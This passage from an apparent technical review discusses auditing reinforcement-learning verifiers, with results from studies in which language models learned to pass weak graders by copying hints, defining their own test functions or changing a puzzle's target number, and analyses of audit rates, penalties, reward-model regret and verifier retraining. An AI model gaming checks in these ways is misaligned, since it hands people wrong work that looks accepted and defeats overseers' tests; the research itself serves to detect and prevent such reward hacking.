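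They first trained Qwen2-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, on examples of solving the task, copying the hint and giving rejected answers. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 responses per round. The table gives averages over five runs for one mixture of examples:

| Training | Share of accepted responses audited | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
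| Verifier only | 0 | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Projected correction | All | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | Half | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Correction without projection | All | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Correction without projection | Half | 99.1% | 97.2% |
| Correction without projection | A quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% |

The improvement in this task clearly came from the audits. The projection did not improve the final result, but it did help earlier. With full auditing, correctness after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

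The experiment is an existence proof on an easy case. The model is tiny by current standards, and the researchers had taught it the error that the verifier accepted. There was essentially one shortcut, copying the hint, so auditing a few copied answers gave information about all the others. A model trained on real code might find dozens of unrelated shortcuts, some rare. The comparison also leaves out a learner that uses the audited labels directly as its reward, so it doesn't show how much the special correction adds.

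The runs used 72 audits on average for 320 responses, about a quarter of the roughly 293 used under full auditing. That is not a sparse rate, but the runs were very short, and T^(2/3) is about 47 for 320 responses. The result therefore gives little indication of whether a model trained on a million responses would need 250,000 audits (a quarter), 10,000 (T^(2/3)) or only a few hundred.

### Where to audit and how hard to push

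In a larger experiment, random audits at a similar rate failed. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems, where a response could pass by defining its own test function, which the grader ran. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown-Code, an arithmetic puzzle where a response could pass by changing the target number in its solution file. An audit was a stricter automatic check, such as the problem's real test suite.

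In both cases, Li and colleagues started from a model that already produced accepted errors in about a quarter of its responses, and continued for 40 steps of 256 responses. In LeetCode, a pass earned 3.5, an ordinary failure earned 0.5, and an accepted error that an audit caught usually earned −2.5. The last column gives the share of all responses that were accepted errors in the final ten steps:

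| LeetCode audits | Share of accepted responses audited | Accepted errors at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53% |
| Random responses | 33% | 46% to 56% |
| Random groups | 33% | 36% to 52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 33% | Close to 0 |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 20% | 0.1% and 0.3% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 10% | 40% and 45% |

A rough calculation explains why random audits failed. With audits of a third of accepted responses, an accepted error earns about ⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 3.5 = 1.5 on average. An honest failure earns only 0.5, so training still favours the error. At this penalty, random audits would have to reach half of the accepted responses to remove the advantage. Raters who make false claims face the same trade-off between the audit rate and the penalty. (The calculation is only approximate here, because GRPO standardises the rewards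 in each group.)

The successful method takes advantage of this standardisation. If only one of the 16 responses to a question passes, its standardised reward is 3.75, whereas if twelve pass, each gets about 0.56. An accepted error therefore has the most influence when few other responses pass, so Li and colleagues audit those groups first. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of these audits found an error, compared with 44% to 46% for random groups. Over the whole run, the method used about half as many audits, because its budget was a share of accepted responses, and accepted responses became rarer as the errors disappeared.

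The size of the penalty mattered as much as the choice of groups. Suppose four responses in a group are accepted errors and the other twelve are ordinary failures. If audits lower the four rewards from 3.5 to 0.5, all 16 rewards are equal and the group has no effect on training. Lowering them to −2.5 instead pushes the model away from the errors as strongly as the original rewards pushed it towards them. Auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes in each step left 46% accepted errors when the corrected reward was 0.5 and 0.04% when it was −2.5. Even auditing every accepted response left 21%, 1% and 8% in three runs with a corrected reward of 0.5.

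Moya and colleagues succeeded with random audits at a 25% rate because they counted each audited error four times and made the correction at least as large as the ordinary update. Li and colleagues tried two similar weightings in Countdown-Code, at an audit rate of 28%. Both removed nearly all accepted errors, but accuracy on new problems ended 6 to 12 points lower than with the method that audits low-pass groups first. Auditing everything gave accuracy within about two points of that method. The weighted corrections are designed to match a full audit's update on average, so the extra randomness probably caused the drop in accuracy, although Li and colleagues could not identify which part of it was responsible.

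Removing accepted errors also didn't always produce more correct responses. In LeetCode, Li and colleagues found no detectable difference in correctness between the method that removed the errors and the random-group audits that left them. In Countdown-Code, the corresponding comparison showed a gain of 5.3 points on new problems, in a single pair of runs.

The lowest audit rate that worked was 10%, and it worked only after Li and colleagues strengthened the correction. They ran each version once. They also audited with reliable programs that took little compute. If an auditor consistently missed certain errors, the same harsh penalties would push the model towards those errors.

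### Few labelled questions and many unlabelled ones

Other experiments use the trusted labels for whole questions instead of single responses. Each label is a reference answer that can be used to grade every response to its question, like an audit that scores all actions at once. For questions without a reference answer, the model's most frequent answer can serve as a substitute. This works badly when most of the sampled answers contain the same mistake, because training then makes that mistake even more common.

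*TraPO* (2025) uses a small labelled set to keep such self-generated rewards tied to the truth. In *GeoMin*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use labelled questions to learn how the model's internal features differ between correct and incorrect responses, then use these differences to judge which self-generated rewards to trust. They report results 4.1% better than the strongest competing methods, and better than full supervision while using only 10% of the labels. Since the full set of labels contains at least as much information, the advantage over full supervision must come from how the method trains, and is not evidence that the other 90% of labels are worthless.

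*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) is closer to an audit policy, because it chooses which questions to label under a limited budget. *DE-Venus* (2026) combines question selection, substitute rewards and noisy-label correction, and warns that unreliable labels can cause harmful updates. All these methods also depend on coverage, because a small labelled set may not reveal a mistake that the model makes only on unlabelled questions.

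### Low training error does not guarantee low regret

Designers can also use trusted labels to train a reward model, which then scores every response. Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues show, in a summary of their 2025 ICML paper, that this approach can fail badly even when the reward model's error on its training data is small.

Suppose one style of answer is always wrong but makes up only 0.05% of the training data. A reward model could score every other answer perfectly and score this style slightly higher than the rest. The model's average error would be just over 0.05% of the reward range. But a policy that maximises the model's score would use the wrong style every time, so the policy's regret would be as large as possible. Fluri and colleagues give the example of harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space, which would rarely appear in training data.

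A small enough error guarantees low regret if the training data gives every action in every state some probability. However, the error allowed by Fluri and colleagues' guarantee is proportional to the probability of the rarest state-action pair. A language model has so many possible responses that this requirement is impossibly strict. In some problems no dataset is good enough. If there are 1,000 bad policies and no two ever produce the same response, then in any dataset the responses of at least one policy must have a share of 0.1% or less. A reward model with an average error of 0.1% could then lead to that policy.

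Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point doesn't remove the problem in general, though the bad responses then have to be even rarer in the data for it to occur. These are worst-case results, and Fluri and colleagues don't estimate how often training would produce such a reward model. An error rate measured on old responses can become irrelevant once the policy starts producing different ones, so audits have to include responses from the current policy.

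### Auditing a verifier while the policy improves

Auditing only current responses can be misleading too. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies tasks in which a response must meet two conditions. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the answer must be in a box and must be right. A component verifier scores only the format. The designer tests this verifier on fresh responses, but labels them by whether they meet both conditions.

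The test measures the *AUC*, the probability that the verifier scores a random success above a random failure. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Let w be the share of failures that have the right format and fail only because the answer is wrong. Then

AUC = (1 − w) · A_own + w · A_cross.

A_own compares successes with format failures, which the verifier should detect. A_cross compares successes with wrong answers in the right format. A format verifier is not expected to distinguish these, so A_cross is about 0.5.

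| GSM8K | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that meet both conditions | 30% | 65% |
| Responses in the right format | 42% | 98% |
| Share w of failures in the right format | 16% | 96% |
| A_own | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Overall AUC | 0.92 | 0.51 |

The verifier judges format as well as before, but it looks useless in the audit because the policy has learned the format and almost all remaining failures have other causes. Even a perfect format verifier's audit score would drop from 0.92 to 0.52.

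A designer who chose verifiers by this audit could pick the worse one. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with GoEmotions, a collection of short texts with emotion labels, where the component verifier was supposed to detect annoyance and the other condition was the absence of gratitude. The specialised verifier had an AUC of 0.68 on annoyance, and a verifier that mixed in information about gratitude had only 0.57. On the overall audit, the specialised one scored 0.44 and the mixed one 0.68. (They chose this pair of emotions after seeing the data, so it demonstrates that the reversal can happen, not how often it does.)

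Retraining the verifier in response to a bad audit can then do real damage. In another experiment, models from the Llama and Phi families proposed programs for processing heart recordings, and the component verifier checked whether a program stayed within limits on time and memory. After training, many sets of proposals contained no violations of these limits at all. Cieślak and Łubiński retrained the verifier on the new proposals in several ways and measured its AUC for the limits on older proposals, which still contained violations:

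| Retraining data | Neural network | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New proposals, labelled by overall success | 0.88 to 0.91 | 0.52 to 0.57 |
| New proposals, labelled for the limits | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.77 to 1.00 |
| The same, plus an equal number of older proposals | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Correct labels were not always enough, because a verifier can't learn to recognise violations that no longer appear in the data. Adding older proposals to the data solved the problem. When the verifier was retrained on overall success, a system that picked the best of 16 proposals broke the limits 1 to 6 percentage points more often, and its success rate was 2 to 6 points lower.

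Cieślak and Łubiński registered six predictions before this study, and five were right. They wrongly predicted that retraining on overall success would raise the audit score by at least 0.05 for the Phi models. The score changed by +0.04 and −0.01, so retraining damaged the verifier without reliably improving the audit score, which had prompted it. The evidence on retraining comes from small verifiers and a single benchmark, and nobody retrained a verifier as large as a language model. The problem also doesn't arise if the designer labels the component directly on a fixed set that includes its failures.

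Measuring A_own from fresh responses requires more labelling as the policy improves. Under the bound of Cieślak and Łubiński, measuring it to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 440 failures of the verifier's own kind. In GSM8K before training, 84% of failures were of this kind, namely format failures, so labelling about 520 failures would be enough. After training, only 4% were, and the number rises to about 11,000. Once the policy stops producing such failures, no number of fresh labels is enough, and the designer has to use stored failures or construct new ones.
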